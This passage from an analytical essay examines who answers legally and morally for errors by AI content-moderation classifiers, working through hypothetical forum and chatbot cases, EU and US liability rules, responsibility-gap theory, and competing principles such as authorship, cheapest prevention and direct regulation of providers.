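The legal reasoning applies much less to forums. US employment discrimination laws can make an employer's agent liable, so Mobley's claim against Workday depended on Workday being an agent. No comparable law makes a forum liable to a member for wrongly blocking her post, and calling the provider the forum's agent doesn't create that liability. Calling it an agent might even hurt the forum, because principals can be liable for what their agents do on their behalf.

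The closest match is the company that uses a classifier to count its employees' disloyal messages. If a US employer used those counts to decide whom to dismiss, and the model flagged older workers more often, the workers could argue that the provider was the employer's agent. The provider could face a discrimination claim over the employer's use of the model but almost none over the forum's use of it, even if the error rate were the same.

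### The forum's two incidents

| | Likely defendant | Main obstacles | Recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed post, EU | Provider, and perhaps a commercial deployer that built its own system | Proving a defect and its effect on this post; a missing national law | Contribution under national law, subject to the contract |
| Blocked story, EU | Platform | Small or unproven loss | Deployer's contract claim against the provider |
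| Missed post, US | Provider | No settled duty to the reader; a possible Section 230 defence | Contract and state law |
| Blocked story, US | Neither has much to fear | Section 230 and the lack of a legal claim | Little to recover |

The missed post is the only incident likely to produce a large payment, and the provider may be easier to sue for it than the volunteer forum in both the EU and the US. This is true in the EU because the provider makes a product and the forum may not. It is true in the US because Section 230(c)(1) protects the forum from liability for its users' posts, while nobody has settled how far (c)(2)(B) protects a filter that let the post through.

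If a US court ordered the provider to pay, the provider could seek reimbursement from the forum under the indemnity in its terms. The forum might then owe money for a post even though Section 230 protected it from being sued over that post directly. The forum could argue that Section 230 should also block the provider's claim, but the provider would say that it was enforcing the forum's promise, not treating the forum as the post's publisher.

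## Cases in which neither party answers

Product liability law gives the provider a reason to answer for one kind of error, in which the classifier misses a post that injures someone. For several other errors, neither the provider nor the deployer has to answer. The table combines the main duties under EU law with the promises to deployers in OpenAI's and Hive's standard terms.

| Duty | Wrongful blocking | Missed harm | What the provider owes the deployer |
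|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the decision | Host, to the author | None, unless someone reports the post; the host must then tell that person what it decided | Help with data protection requests, if it processes the data for the deployer |
| Correct the decision | Platform, after a justified complaint; none for a small forum, unless data protection law requires a review | None until the host knows of an illegal post; it must then act or risk liability | None |
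| Correct the cause | None, except that very large platforms must reduce systemic risks | None, with the same exception | None |
| Compensate | Platform, for a breach that caused a proven loss | Provider, for an injury from a defect; perhaps a commercial deployer, or a platform that ignored a report | At most a year's fees (OpenAI) or $100 (Hive), with few exceptions |

The provider owes a user something in only one of these cells. The forum may have to explain why it blocked the recovery story, but nobody has to fix the model that misclassified it. In the United States, Section 230 would probably change most of the compensation row to "none" as well.

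It isn't always unjust that neither the classifier provider nor the deployer answers for an error, because sometimes nobody could reasonably have prevented it. Identifying these cases requires examining what each party controlled and knew.

### Many hands and responsibility gaps

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described a similar problem in government in 1980. So many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. He called this the problem of many hands. Thompson held individual officials responsible if their acts or omissions helped cause the outcome and they didn't act in ignorance or under compulsion, though ignorance is a poor excuse for someone who should have known better. He didn't want to blame only the most senior official, who may have had little to do with the decision, or to blame everyone collectively,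 which hides the differences between officials.

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea of many hands to software, as one of four barriers to accountability. The others are bugs, which people come to accept as inevitable; the habit of blaming the computer; and companies that own software without accepting liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, which she co-wrote, revisits them. All four barriers are easy to find in content moderation. For example, a forum that tells a member "the AI flagged your post" is blaming the computer. Hive keeps ownership of a custom model that a customer helped to design, while limiting its liability to $100.

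Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. Neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can fully do this, so there may be nobody we can fairly blame. His argument applies better to single verdicts than to error rates. The provider could hardly have predicted that its model would score one recovery story at 0.83, but it could have measured how often the model flags recovery stories.

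Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) divided the responsibility gap into four:

- In a culpability gap, something that looks like wrongdoing has happened, but nobody deserves the blame.
- In a moral accountability gap, people can't explain their own part in what a system did.
- In a public accountability gap, citizens can't get an explanation from the officials who use a system.
- In an active responsibility gap, the people who build and use a system don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the means or motivation to fulfil it.

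A forum volunteer who can't explain why a classifier flagged a post faces a moral accountability gap, even if the volunteer did nothing wrong. The public accountability gap concerns public bodies, so it applies to a private forum only by analogy.

Four questions about each party help in assessing the cases below. Could it have prevented the harm (control)? Did it know about the problem, or should it have known (knowledge)? Did it fall short of reasonable expectations (fault)? Does any law or contract make it answerable for the harm (legal duty)?

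### A blocked message to a chatbot

Suppose a small company in the EU offers a wellbeing chatbot that deletes each conversation when it ends. A user types that she keeps thinking about cutting herself and asks how to tell her sister. A filter the company buys from a provider scores the message 0.9 for self-harm, and the chatbot replies only that it can't help.

If she had posted the same words on a forum, the forum would have had to give her reasons for removing them. The chatbot doesn't show her messages to anyone else or store them, so the company is probably neither a platform nor a host under the Digital Services Act. The filter isn't high-risk under the AI Act. Data protection law would entitle her to an explanation only if the block had a legal or similarly significant effect on her, and blocking a single message probably didn't have one.

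The company had considerable control, since it chose the filter, the threshold and the reply, and could have shown the user a helpline number. It could also have known about the problem, because a few test messages would have revealed it. Turning away someone in distress with one unhelpful sentence also seems careless. The missing condition is legal duty, since nothing requires the company to explain or reconsider the block, and the filter's provider has no relationship with the user.

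The company may also struggle to find out what went wrong if its chatbot runs on another firm's language model. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes how model developers and deployers each add hidden instructions, called system prompts, often without seeing what the others have added. In some supply chains, nobody is well placed to see them all. The refusal might therefore come from the filter, the company's own instructions or the model developer's.

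The researchers also tested whether the position of an instruction matters by giving six commercial models information about 50 demographic groups, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. The models' descriptions of the groups were more biased when the information was in the system prompt. A company that tested only its own part of the prompt could miss this kind of effect.

### The forum's block after a silent update

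The provider's unannounced update raised the score of a recovery story from 0.76 to 0.83, above the forum's threshold of 0.8, so the forum blocked the story.

If the Digital Services Act applies to the forum, the volunteers must give the author reasons. They can name the rule and say that software made the decision, but they can't tell her that the forum would have left her story up a week earlier, because they don't know. Because the forum is a small service, they don't have to run a formal complaints system. The provider's terms allow the update, and the author has no contract with the provider.

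Both parties had some control, but the volunteers didn't know that the model had changed, and the provider didn't know where the forum had set its threshold. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why an organisation that uses AI may be unaware of a risk from its suppliers: a supplier keeps the information to itself, the supplier doesn't know either, or the risk arises only when components interact. The first and third apply here, since the provider did not disclose the update and the wrongful block came from applying an old threshold to a new score.

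*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) calls the limit of what each organisation can see the "accountability horizon". An organisation usually knows its direct suppliers and customers, and perhaps theirs, but little about anyone further away. Even organisations that deal directly with each other have incomplete information. Providers often don't know how customers use a service, and customers often can't see how the provider built and tested it. The paper concludes that in many cases nobody knows enough about both development and use to assess the risks reliably.

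The volunteers' ignorance is a good excuse on the first day, but anyone who checked the daily number of blocked posts would notice the jump. If the volunteers take a week to check, the update will have caused 693 additional wrongful blocks. After a month, they no longer meet Thompson's condition for excusing ignorance, because they should have known by then. The forum can therefore be blameless towards the first people whose posts it blocks and at fault towards later ones, even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

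The main condition missing for the provider is a legal duty. It knew about the update and could have announced it, but no law or contract required it to. Cobbe and colleagues offer a commercial explanation for such silence, which is that a large provider depends very little on any one customer, though the customer may depend on it for something essential.

### A rule with two reasonable readings

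A forum's classifier treats "encourage" as urging someone to act, so it allows a member's post saying that cutting was the only thing that ever calmed her down. Another member reads the post that night and hurts himself.

Most careful readers would have allowed the post, so the classifier's reading was permissible, and it would be hard to prove the product was defective. An audit would probably call this a policy error, because clearer wording could have prevented the result. But almost every rule contains a word that someone could have defined more precisely, and the volunteers had no warning that this word mattered. A volunteer who checked the post by hand would probably have left it up.

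Both parties had control, because the forum could have defined the word and the provider could have built a model that sends doubtful posts to a person. But nobody behaved unreasonably, so nobody is at fault, and the injured member is in what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call a culpability gap. The gap isn't specific to AI, since it would also exist if a conscientious human moderator had made the decision.

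Such cases aren't rare. Even under the full text of r/AskReddit's rules, about 7% of decisions could have gone either way, according to Reddit's auditing model. If the forum and the provider count as errors only decisions that the policy clearly rules out, this case won't appear in either party's error figures, however badly the member was hurt.

The forum still has the other duties even if it isn't to blame. The volunteers can explain how they understood the rule, take the post down and settle what "encourage" means.

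### One error on 500 forums

Suppose 500 support forums use the same hosted classifier, which mistakes posts about getting a tattoo over old scars for descriptions of self-injury. Each forum wrongly blocks four such posts a month, and about 5% of their authors complain.

| | One forum | All 500 forums |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly blocked tattoo posts per month | 4 | 2,000 |
| Complaints about them per month | 0.2 | 100 |
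| Complaints about all wrongful blocks per month | About 150 | About 75,000 |

On average, a forum would get one complaint about a tattoo post every five months, among roughly 750 others. If complaints arrive independently, only about 9 of the 500 forums would receive two or more in the same month. Someone who could read all the complaints together would see 100 about tattoo posts every month and might well spot the pattern. No one can do this, because posters complain to their own forums and the provider hears nothing unless the volunteers pass the complaints on.

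Even a careful forum could miss the problem. The volunteers block about 5,670 posts a month. If they reviewed a random sample of 200 of these, they would have only about a 13% chance of finding even one tattoo post, and they would then have to recognise it as part of a pattern.

Sharing a classifier also removes a protection that users once had. Suppose a member posts her story on five forums with the same rules, and each forum's classifier has a 10% chance of blocking it. The chance that all five block it is 1 in 100,000 if the forums use different classifiers that make independent mistakes, but 10% if they share one classifier and one threshold. Different classifiers usually share some weaknesses, so the actual chance with different classifiers lies somewhere between these figures.

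Cobbe and colleagues observe that a fault in a provider's service passes to every application that depends on it. Customers may notice it only when something unexpected happens, and even then they may be unable to tell which part of the chain is at fault. Hive's contract makes this harder by banning customers from disclosing its output, which stops forums from freely comparing scores. The EU's database of moderation decisions doesn't help either, because it doesn't name the classifier's provider.

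Public sources on the AI industry are too coarse to fill the gap. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to map relationships between about 9,700 organisations. Researchers can use the map to find companies that many others depend on. But the team started its searches from 36 large model developers, and public documents omit private deals, so a volunteer-run forum is unlikely to appear.

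The forums are not accountable because they do not know about the error. The provider controls the model and could find the error by collecting its customers' complaints or testing the classifier on posts about scars, but it has no legal duty to act. Wrongly blocked tattoo stories rarely cause losses that anyone can claim for, and the duty to reduce systemic risks applies only to very large services.

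### Why people upstream don't go looking

One explanation for the provider's inaction is that its engineers don't regard the forums' errors as theirs. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI in companies, universities and open-source projects.

The interviewees readily accepted that AI can do harm but usually thought preventing it was someone else's job. One who worked on general-purpose tools compared himself to someone who builds a pipe-making machine and whose customer uses the pipes as gun barrels. An engineer who built machine translation demonstrations from existing components didn't take full responsibility for the framework he used, and thought the client who deployed the service should answer for the results. A technical lead close to the end users was relieved that program managers dealt with customers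 for him.

Widder and Nafus trace this attitude partly to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts that people can work on without knowing the details of the rest. Modularity makes large systems manageable but also encourages engineers to treat anything outside their own part as out of scope. The pressure to grow has a similar effect. One interviewee knew all his current clients but didn't think he could keep track of 10,000.

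The same interviews contain evidence that people upstream can do more than they tend to think. Two teams made misuse harder, though they couldn't rule it out. One removed parts of its software that would have made it easy to turn face detection into face recognition. The other kept postponing a project to track garment workers until the client gave up.

The study wasn't about moderation, and its 27 interviews can't show how common either attitude is, but the pattern would explain a lot about the 500 forums. The provider's engineer can say that each forum chooses its own threshold, and the volunteer can answer that the model flagged the post. Both statements are true, but if both people stop there, nobody investigates the tattoo stories.

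### The hiring study

Employers that use AI to screen job applicants face a similar problem. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) reviews research from three databases and analyses the EU's AI Act, Colorado's AI law and New York City's Local Law 144. It argues why the source of bias is hard to find, but does not measure any hiring systems.

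One analysis describes four obstacles, which it calls convolutions. Evaluation convolution means that testing each component separately can miss bias that appears only when the components work together. Attribution convolution means that nobody can identify which component caused the bias once it has been found. Remediation convolution means that the party with the legal duty to fix the problem lacks the technical power to do so. Accountability convolution is the combined result, in which no party has both the knowledge and the control to ensure that the whole system is fair.

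A hypothetical hiring system shows how evaluation convolution can happen. Under the four-fifths rule, a US guideline, a selection process raises concern if one group's success rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's. Suppose a CV parser, a ranking model and the employer's threshold each let through 90% of the remaining applicants from one group and 80% from another. Each stage passes the test, since 80/90 is about 89%. But after all three stages, 72.9% of the first group and 51.2% of the second remain, a ratio of only 70%. The party responsible for each stage could publish an accurate audit showing that its stage passes, even though the system as a whole fails.

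Sharma and Molamohammadi illustrate all four obstacles with a fictional employer that uses a vendor's matching model. Eighteen months into the contract, the vendor buys the company behind the model, and the model then in use no longer matches its fairness documentation. When a recruiter notices that some groups fare badly, the vendor blames the employer's thresholds and the employer blames the vendor's model. The vendor refuses a wider audit, citing trade secrets, and every party has still met its own obligations.

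New York City's law requires employers to commission yearly bias audits and publish summaries, but puts no duties on vendors. Earlier research found that only 5% of employers had posted the reports, and an analysis of 116 audits found missing demographic data and unclear methods. A law that places every duty on the deployer can therefore fail in practice even when it is clear who is responsible.

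Sharma and Molamohammadi go too far in concluding that no single party could audit the whole system even if everyone cooperated. Their main recommendation is an audit of the whole system, which would make sense only if cooperating parties could give an auditor enough information. Their argument better supports the weaker conclusion that no party can audit the system alone and that the others aren't required to help.

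### Are the gaps just choices?

*No One to Blame* (2026) sorts the obstacles into nine categories, including gaps between organisations, and presents each as a condition under which accountability can't be achieved. Sceptics think this kind of language lets people off too easily. The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that whether a responsibility gap opens depends on human choices, not on how complex the technology is. On this view, if nobody can explain a classifier's verdict, whoever decided to use the classifier without arranging for an explanation should be held accountable.

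Sceptics find some of their best evidence in contracts. Cobbe and colleagues cite Nissenbaum's complaint that software companies in the 1990s claimed every right of ownership but denied responsibility for defects, leaving a "vacuum" of accountability. They argue that hosted services have extended the practice, because a provider can now change or withdraw a product after the customer has built something on it. Providers do not have to write such terms in order to offer machine learning.

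The four cases support the sceptics to different degrees:

| Case | What fails for the deployer | What fails for the provider | A choice that could have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked chatbot message | Legal duty | Legal duty | The company offers a helpline and a way to appeal |
| Silent update | Knowledge, at first | Legal duty | The provider announces the update |
| Two reasonable readings | Fault | Fault | Hardly any before the first injury |
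| Error on 500 forums | Knowledge | Legal duty | The provider collects and compares complaints |

The sceptics are right about the chatbot. The company could have treated the user better at almost no cost. Lawmakers decided which services must give reasons, and they could have decided differently, though their decision was defensible because a private refusal doesn't remove anyone's speech from public view.

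They are mostly right about the silent update too, at least for the provider, which could have given the forum the knowledge it lacked by sending customers a short message. The volunteers are harder to judge. They chose to let a score block posts automatically, but reviewing every flagged post would have taken more than six hours a day, so the realistic alternative may have been to leave the forum unmoderated. Thompson's excuse of compulsion doesn't quite fit them, because they could have closed the forum, but a choice between poor options deserves less blame than one made to save a company money.

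The error on 500 forums separates the provider's responsibility from the forums' more clearly. A forum that reviewed 200 blocked posts would have found about 100 wrongful blocks, but probably none of the tattoo posts. So the sceptics' charge that someone deployed the system without checks doesn't explain why the forum missed this error. It does fit a provider that never asked its customers what they were seeing. Even the provider might not have anticipated tattoos over scars before release, so it would be more at fault for having no way to hear about the mistake than for making it.

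The sceptics' reply largely fails in only one case, the ambiguous rule. Although someone did choose to use a classifier, more human checking would probably have produced the same verdict. Forbidding every post that describes cutting as a relief would have avoided the injury, but it would also have silenced many of the people the forum exists to support. Choosing to run a risk also doesn't make someone to blame for everything that results, especially when every available policy carries some risk. But the volunteers lose this excuse once they learn about the injury, because they will have had warning if they leave "encourage" undefined and another member is hurt in the same way.

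## Competing principles for dividing the responsibility

If the volunteers are responsible for a second injury because they knew of the risk from the first, their responsibility depends on what they knew. Other principles assign responsibility to whoever wrote the rule, whoever could have prevented the injury at the lowest cost, or whoever the injured member can most easily hold to account. Lawmakers can also regulate the classifier's provider directly.

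### Authorship

Under one principle, whoever writes a definition of harm is accountable for it. The writer chose what to forbid and is usually the only one who can explain why. The principle also stops a deployer from blaming the software for a rule the deployer wrote, and stops a provider from covertly adding its own values to a customer's rules.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, took a similar approach when the advertising group Omnicom bought its rival Interpublic for $13.5 billion. The FTC alleged that advertising agencies had coordinated their decisions not to advertise on certain websites. Its *Decision and Order*, issued in September 2025, bars Omnicom from relying on exclusion lists based on political viewpoints, adherence to a third party's journalistic standards or commitment to diversity when it decides where its clients' US advertisements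 appear. Omnicom may still apply such a list if a particular client directs its development, which the FTC's summary calls "express and individualized direction" (FTC, 2025), but it can't offer that list to another client.

The FTC's later order against the agency WPP, *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026), is worded slightly differently. It allows lists "developed, acquired, or adopted" at the advertiser's express direction, so WPP's clients can apparently choose a ready-made list. If the same rules applied to classifiers, a forum that pasted in a provider's self-harm template would count as the template's author under WPP's order but perhaps not under Omnicom's. The FTC says the six biggest agencies are now all under similar orders.

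These orders are imperfect precedents because they settle competition claims without any admission that the agencies broke the law, and they determine who may choose a list but not who pays if it wrongly includes a publisher. However, they require Omnicom to report each year how often a publisher appears on the political exclusion lists that clients directed, and this requirement would transfer well. A classifier provider could publish similar counts, which would show how many supposedly independent policies forbid the same thing.

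The approach can also shut out expertise. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, sued the FTC in February 2026. MediaPost's *FTC Withdraws Demand For Information From NewsGuard* reports that the company objects to the Omnicom condition because it restricts NewsGuard's ability to contract with the agency. Perlman's (2026) *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that a federal appeals court questioned NewsGuard's lawyer in October about the harm the company had suffered. Public Knowledge's *The FTC’s Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger* argues that advertisers may lose the most. The forum is like a small advertiser here, and a rule that made its volunteers write every definition themselves would probably leave them with a worse policy.

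A more basic difficulty is that the policy's text only partly defines harm, as the models' differing verdicts under Bluesky's rules showed. The provider could be said to define whatever the text leaves open, but the parties would then have to agree on how much it leaves open, which is usually what they are arguing about.

### Control and knowledge

Reed and colleagues would divide responsibility according to each party's contribution to the risk, its knowledge, its control and its capacity to prevent harm. The regulated organisation that uses the AI would remain mainly responsible, but regulators would also recognise the part its suppliers played. Microsoft funded the research, although the proposal would add to suppliers' duties. The proposal is attractive because it is fair, in that nobody has to answer for something they could neither see nor change.

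The division of responsibility depends heavily on how the factors combine. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who argue that accountability is coherent only if the responsible party has both knowledge and control. After the silent update, each party knew only half of what had gone wrong, so a test that strictly requires both factors could excuse both parties. Weighing the factors instead gives most of the responsibility to the provider, because it knew enough to send a warning and could easily have done so.

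The principle can also reward ignorance. Reed and colleagues point out that an organisation that barely monitors its AI can plausibly claim not to have known about a problem, while one that monitors carefully creates evidence against itself. For example, a provider that tested its classifier on posts about tattoos over scars would have to answer for what it found, but it could claim ignorance if it never ran the test.

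The usual remedy is to hold a party responsible for what it should have known, which requires deciding how much checking is reasonable. A volunteer can check the daily number of blocked posts in a minute, but finding one missed harm by reading unflagged posts takes about 33 hours. It seems fair to expect a volunteer forum to do the first but not the second.

Providers could also manipulate a principle that assigns responsibility by control. A provider could add a setting for how strictly the model reads exceptions, leave it unexplained, and then claim that the deployer controlled every misreading. A setting should count as control only if the deployer can find out what it does.

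### Cheapest prevention

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law can reduce the total cost of accidents by making whoever could avoid them most cheaply pay for them. That party pays even if it didn't behave badly, because it can take the least expensive precaution and having to pay gives it a reason to do so.

Suppose the provider's model misclassifies posts about tattoos over old scars. A deployer can work around the problem by adding examples to its policy and testing them, which costs €200. The provider can retrain the model for €40,000.

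| Deployers affected | Cost of fixing every policy | Cost of fixing the model | Cheaper fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €200 | €40,000 | Policy |
| 200 | €40,000 | €40,000 | Equal |
| 500 | €100,000 | €40,000 | Model |

With 500 deployers, fixing the model saves €60,000. But a court that heard only the forum's dispute would compare the forum's €200 with the €40,000 for fixing the model, and conclude that the forum should have fixed its policy. If 500 courts reasoned this way, the deployers would together spend €100,000 on a problem that could have been fixed for €40,000.

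The deployers could solve this themselves by paying the provider €80 each, which would save each of them €120, but they don't know one another, and each would prefer the others to pay. Placing the duty on the provider avoids this problem, even if the provider then raises its prices by €80 per customer. A provider of a free service might withdraw it instead.

The comparison also assumes that both fixes work. In the invented audit, rewording corrected only 25 of the 60 misreadings. If the policy fix worked at the same proportion of forums, it would help about 208 of them, at €480 per forum helped. A model fix that worked everywhere would cost €80 per forum.

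Whether the error is worth fixing depends on the harm it causes. At 2,000 wrongly blocked tattoo posts a month, the model fix costs about €1.67 for each post it saves in the first year. Calling that a bargain requires someone to decide what it is worth to a person not to have her story blocked, and neither the forum nor the provider bears most of that loss.

The provider also has a reason to exaggerate its costs, since few outsiders can check what retraining involves. In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff suggested a version that requires the court to know less. It assigns the loss to whoever is in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. For the tattoo error, this is probably the provider, if it collects complaints from its customers.

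However, the cheapest fix can be unfair. If the policy fix cost only €50 per forum, all 500 forums could make it for €25,000, but volunteers would have to work around a defect in a commercial product. Worse, the people who post could avoid being blocked, at almost no expense, by never mentioning their scars. If only euros counted, the duty would fall to them, and the forum would lose the stories it exists to share.

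### One answerable party

An injured or silenced user shouldn't have to work out which organisation made the mistake. Under this principle, the deployer, as the organisation she knows, answers to her in full and then recovers what it can from the provider. The two businesses argue about causes without involving her.

Courts and regulators have already held deployers responsible for the output of their automated systems. Blycha and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Reed and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which an automated scoring system at the Dutch tax authority flagged thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected of fraud. The tax authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection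 authority replied that an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output is responsible for it.

The second half of the principle, recovering the provider's share, is much harder. A deployer with a €30,000 claim against Hive could recover only $100 under Hive's standard terms. For the principle to work, deployers would need a right of recourse that standard terms can't remove, at least for faults they couldn't have found. Providers would also have to keep and share records of which model scored the post, because deployers must show a misreading to prove the provider's share.

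The deployer must also be able to pay before it recovers anything. If each year one forum in 500 had to pay €50,000, insurance would cost each forum €100 a year plus the insurer's expenses. But a bad update to a classifier the forums share could cause injuries on many of them in the same month, so an insurer would need larger reserves and would charge more. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability for whoever deploys an AI agent could discourage its use if deployers have no practical way to manage and insure the risk. They are promoting their own technical system as the solution, but the concern doesn't depend on that system.

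Small losses need a different arrangement, because no forum would sue to recover €200 spent correcting the tattoo error. A provider could credit every affected customer once someone confirms the fault, or a group of deployers could bring a joint claim.

Even with all this in place, full liability could lead the forum to block many more harmless posts. Missing a harmful post might cost it €50,000, while wrongly blocking a recovery story costs it almost nothing, so the volunteers would have good reason to lower their threshold for blocking. If the law made deployers pay for injuries without also giving wrongly blocked users a quick and effective remedy, the forum's members could end up worse off.

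### Regulating the provider directly

Regulation can address errors that no customer can notice or afford to dispute. Banks have a similar problem, because many depend on the same few technology suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets financial supervisors oversee critical suppliers as well as the banks that use them. Supervisors can demand information from these suppliers, inspect them and make recommendations. In November 2025 they named the first 19 critical suppliers, including Amazon Web Services and Microsoft. The banks remain responsible for their own compliance.

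The United Kingdom has a comparable regime for "critical third parties". In July 2026, Reed and colleagues expected it to cover major AI providers by the end of the year and to impose governance duties similar to those of regulated financial firms.

DORA's useful idea for classifiers is that a supplier's importance depends on everyone who relies on it. A provider that serves 500 small forums might deserve oversight even if no single forum would. But DORA is mainly about whether technology keeps working and stays secure, and a classifier could do both while misapplying the exceptions in a forum's policy.

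The UK communications regulator, Ofcom, deals with moderation technology more directly, but its rules mostly bind online services. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026), published on 16 November, recommends that certain services use technology that can detect previously unidentified child abuse images. Its 2025 consultation had also proposed automated tools to detect fraud and illegal suicide content. Neither proposal is among the main decisions Ofcom announced in November, but it will consult next spring on technology for a broader range of harms. Ofcom can also order a service, under a separate power, to use accredited technology against terrorism or child abuse content, in which case the classifier itself must meet minimum standards of accuracy.

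| Scheme | Who has the duty | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | Critical technology suppliers, as well as banks | In force, with the first suppliers named |
| UK critical third parties | Named suppliers, as well as financial firms | Major AI providers expected to join |
| Ofcom's recommendations on detection technology | Online services | Waiting for the parliamentary process |
| Ofcom's orders to use accredited technology | Online services | Accreditation can't begin until a minister approves the accuracy standards |

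Ofcom sent the government its final advice on those standards in May 2026. It favoured accreditation based on audits and rejected mandatory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). Audits are presumably cheaper, but they may rely more on evidence from the technology's developer.

An accuracy standard suits child abuse images better than it suits the forum. The law defines those images, so a regulator can test every classifier against the same definition, whereas a policy-following classifier applies each customer's own definition. Good test results may not carry over to a live service either. If only one post in 10,000 broke the rules, fewer than 1% of the flags from the forum's classifier would be correct. Regulators could more easily require providers to report errors and announce updates, since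 those duties don't depend on any particular definition of harm.

### The same three errors under each principle

In the first of three errors from the forum, its policy doesn't say whether "encourage" covers a post that describes cutting as a relief. In the second, the policy plainly allows accounts of relapse, but the classifier blocks one. In the third, an unannounced update to the classifier raises a recovery story's score above the forum's threshold.

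| Principle | Unclear rule | Misread clear rule | Silent update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Forum, or provider if it wrote the template | No clear answer, since the text was sound | No clear answer, since the text didn't change |
| Control and knowledge | Mostly the forum | Mostly the provider | Provider at first, then both |
| Cheapest prevention | Usually the forum | Provider if many forums are affected, otherwise perhaps the forum | Provider |
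| One answerable party | Forum, usually without recourse | Forum, with recourse | Forum, with recourse |
| Direct regulation | Neither, under an accuracy standard | Provider, if its error rate is too high | Provider, if it must announce updates |

The principles come closest to agreeing on silent updates. All except authorship can support holding the provider at least partly responsible, because one message from the provider would replace regular testing by every customer.

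These principles mostly make the forum responsible for an unclear rule, but less so when the rule comes from the provider's template. If 500 forums paste in the same ambiguous sentence, the provider is responsible under both the authorship and easiest-prevention principles, because it wrote the sentence and can correct it once. The control and knowledge principles would divide the responsibility, since each forum could have edited the text but few had the expertise to see the problem.

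The misread rule causes the most disagreement, especially in the 25 audited cases that either party could have prevented. Under the principles of control and knowledge, both parties would share responsibility. Under cheapest prevention, only one would be responsible, but which one could depend on how many customers have the same problem. This is awkward for the volunteers, who would be responsible for a misreading in months when few other forums used the classifier but not when many did.

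Separating the duties resolves some of these conflicts. The person whose post was blocked can complain to the forum and get it restored, while the provider remains responsible for retraining the model. Compensation is harder to divide, because somebody has to bear the loss if the forum can't pay and the provider's contract blocks recourse.

### A say for the people affected

These principles assign responsibility for a definition of harm, but they don't establish that either organisation was entitled to choose it. The choice affects the forum's members, one of whom may lose the only place where she can describe a relapse, while another may read a post that puts him in danger.

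The all-affected principle in political philosophy holds that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that, taken literally, it would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything. Even on a small forum, it is hard to say who should count. Members who write about self-harm, members who find such posts dangerous, and people who left because of them may all want different rules.

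The volunteers can reply that members joined freely and can leave. Their consent gives the forum some authority, particularly if its rules are easy to find and members have other places to go. It gives the provider much less, because members never chose the provider and may face the same classifier on another forum. A provider's expertise is a good reason to listen to its advice on self-harm, but it doesn't entitle the provider to settle disagreements about which stories people may tell.

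To have a real say, members would need to see the policy as the classifier receives it, along with the threshold and some examples of the classifier's decisions. They would also need a way to propose changes, and the volunteers would have to respond with reasons. The forum would have to let people take part under a pseudonym, since nobody should have to reveal a history of self-harm to influence the rules about it.

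A simple vote wouldn't always be fair. If 30 of a forum's 1,000 members use a reclaimed slur among themselves, the other 970 could outvote them and ban it. The people a slur targets have a stronger claim to decide how they may use it. Chance and Chang relied on a similar idea when they compared classifiers with the judgments of people from the relevant communities. But these groups shouldn't have the final word on everything, because their members may disagree and their choices may harm others.

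The members would also need influence over the provider, because they can persuade the volunteers to rewrite a sentence but can't make Hive separate old scars from fresh wounds. The provider could pay a panel of affected people from many of its customers' services to review recurring complaints and changes to its categories. It would have to publish its reasons whenever it rejected the panel's advice, since otherwise it could use the panel mainly for publicity.

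Forum members shouldn't become liable for a rule because they voted on it. On a strict authorship view, members who voted to allow posts describing cutting as a relief would have to answer to a man who read one and hurt himself. That would punish people for taking part and let the forum use their vote to avoid responsibility. The forum should still explain the rule, reconsider it after the injury and pay any compensation it owes. It should also consult former members about the rule, because the injured man may never come back to vote.
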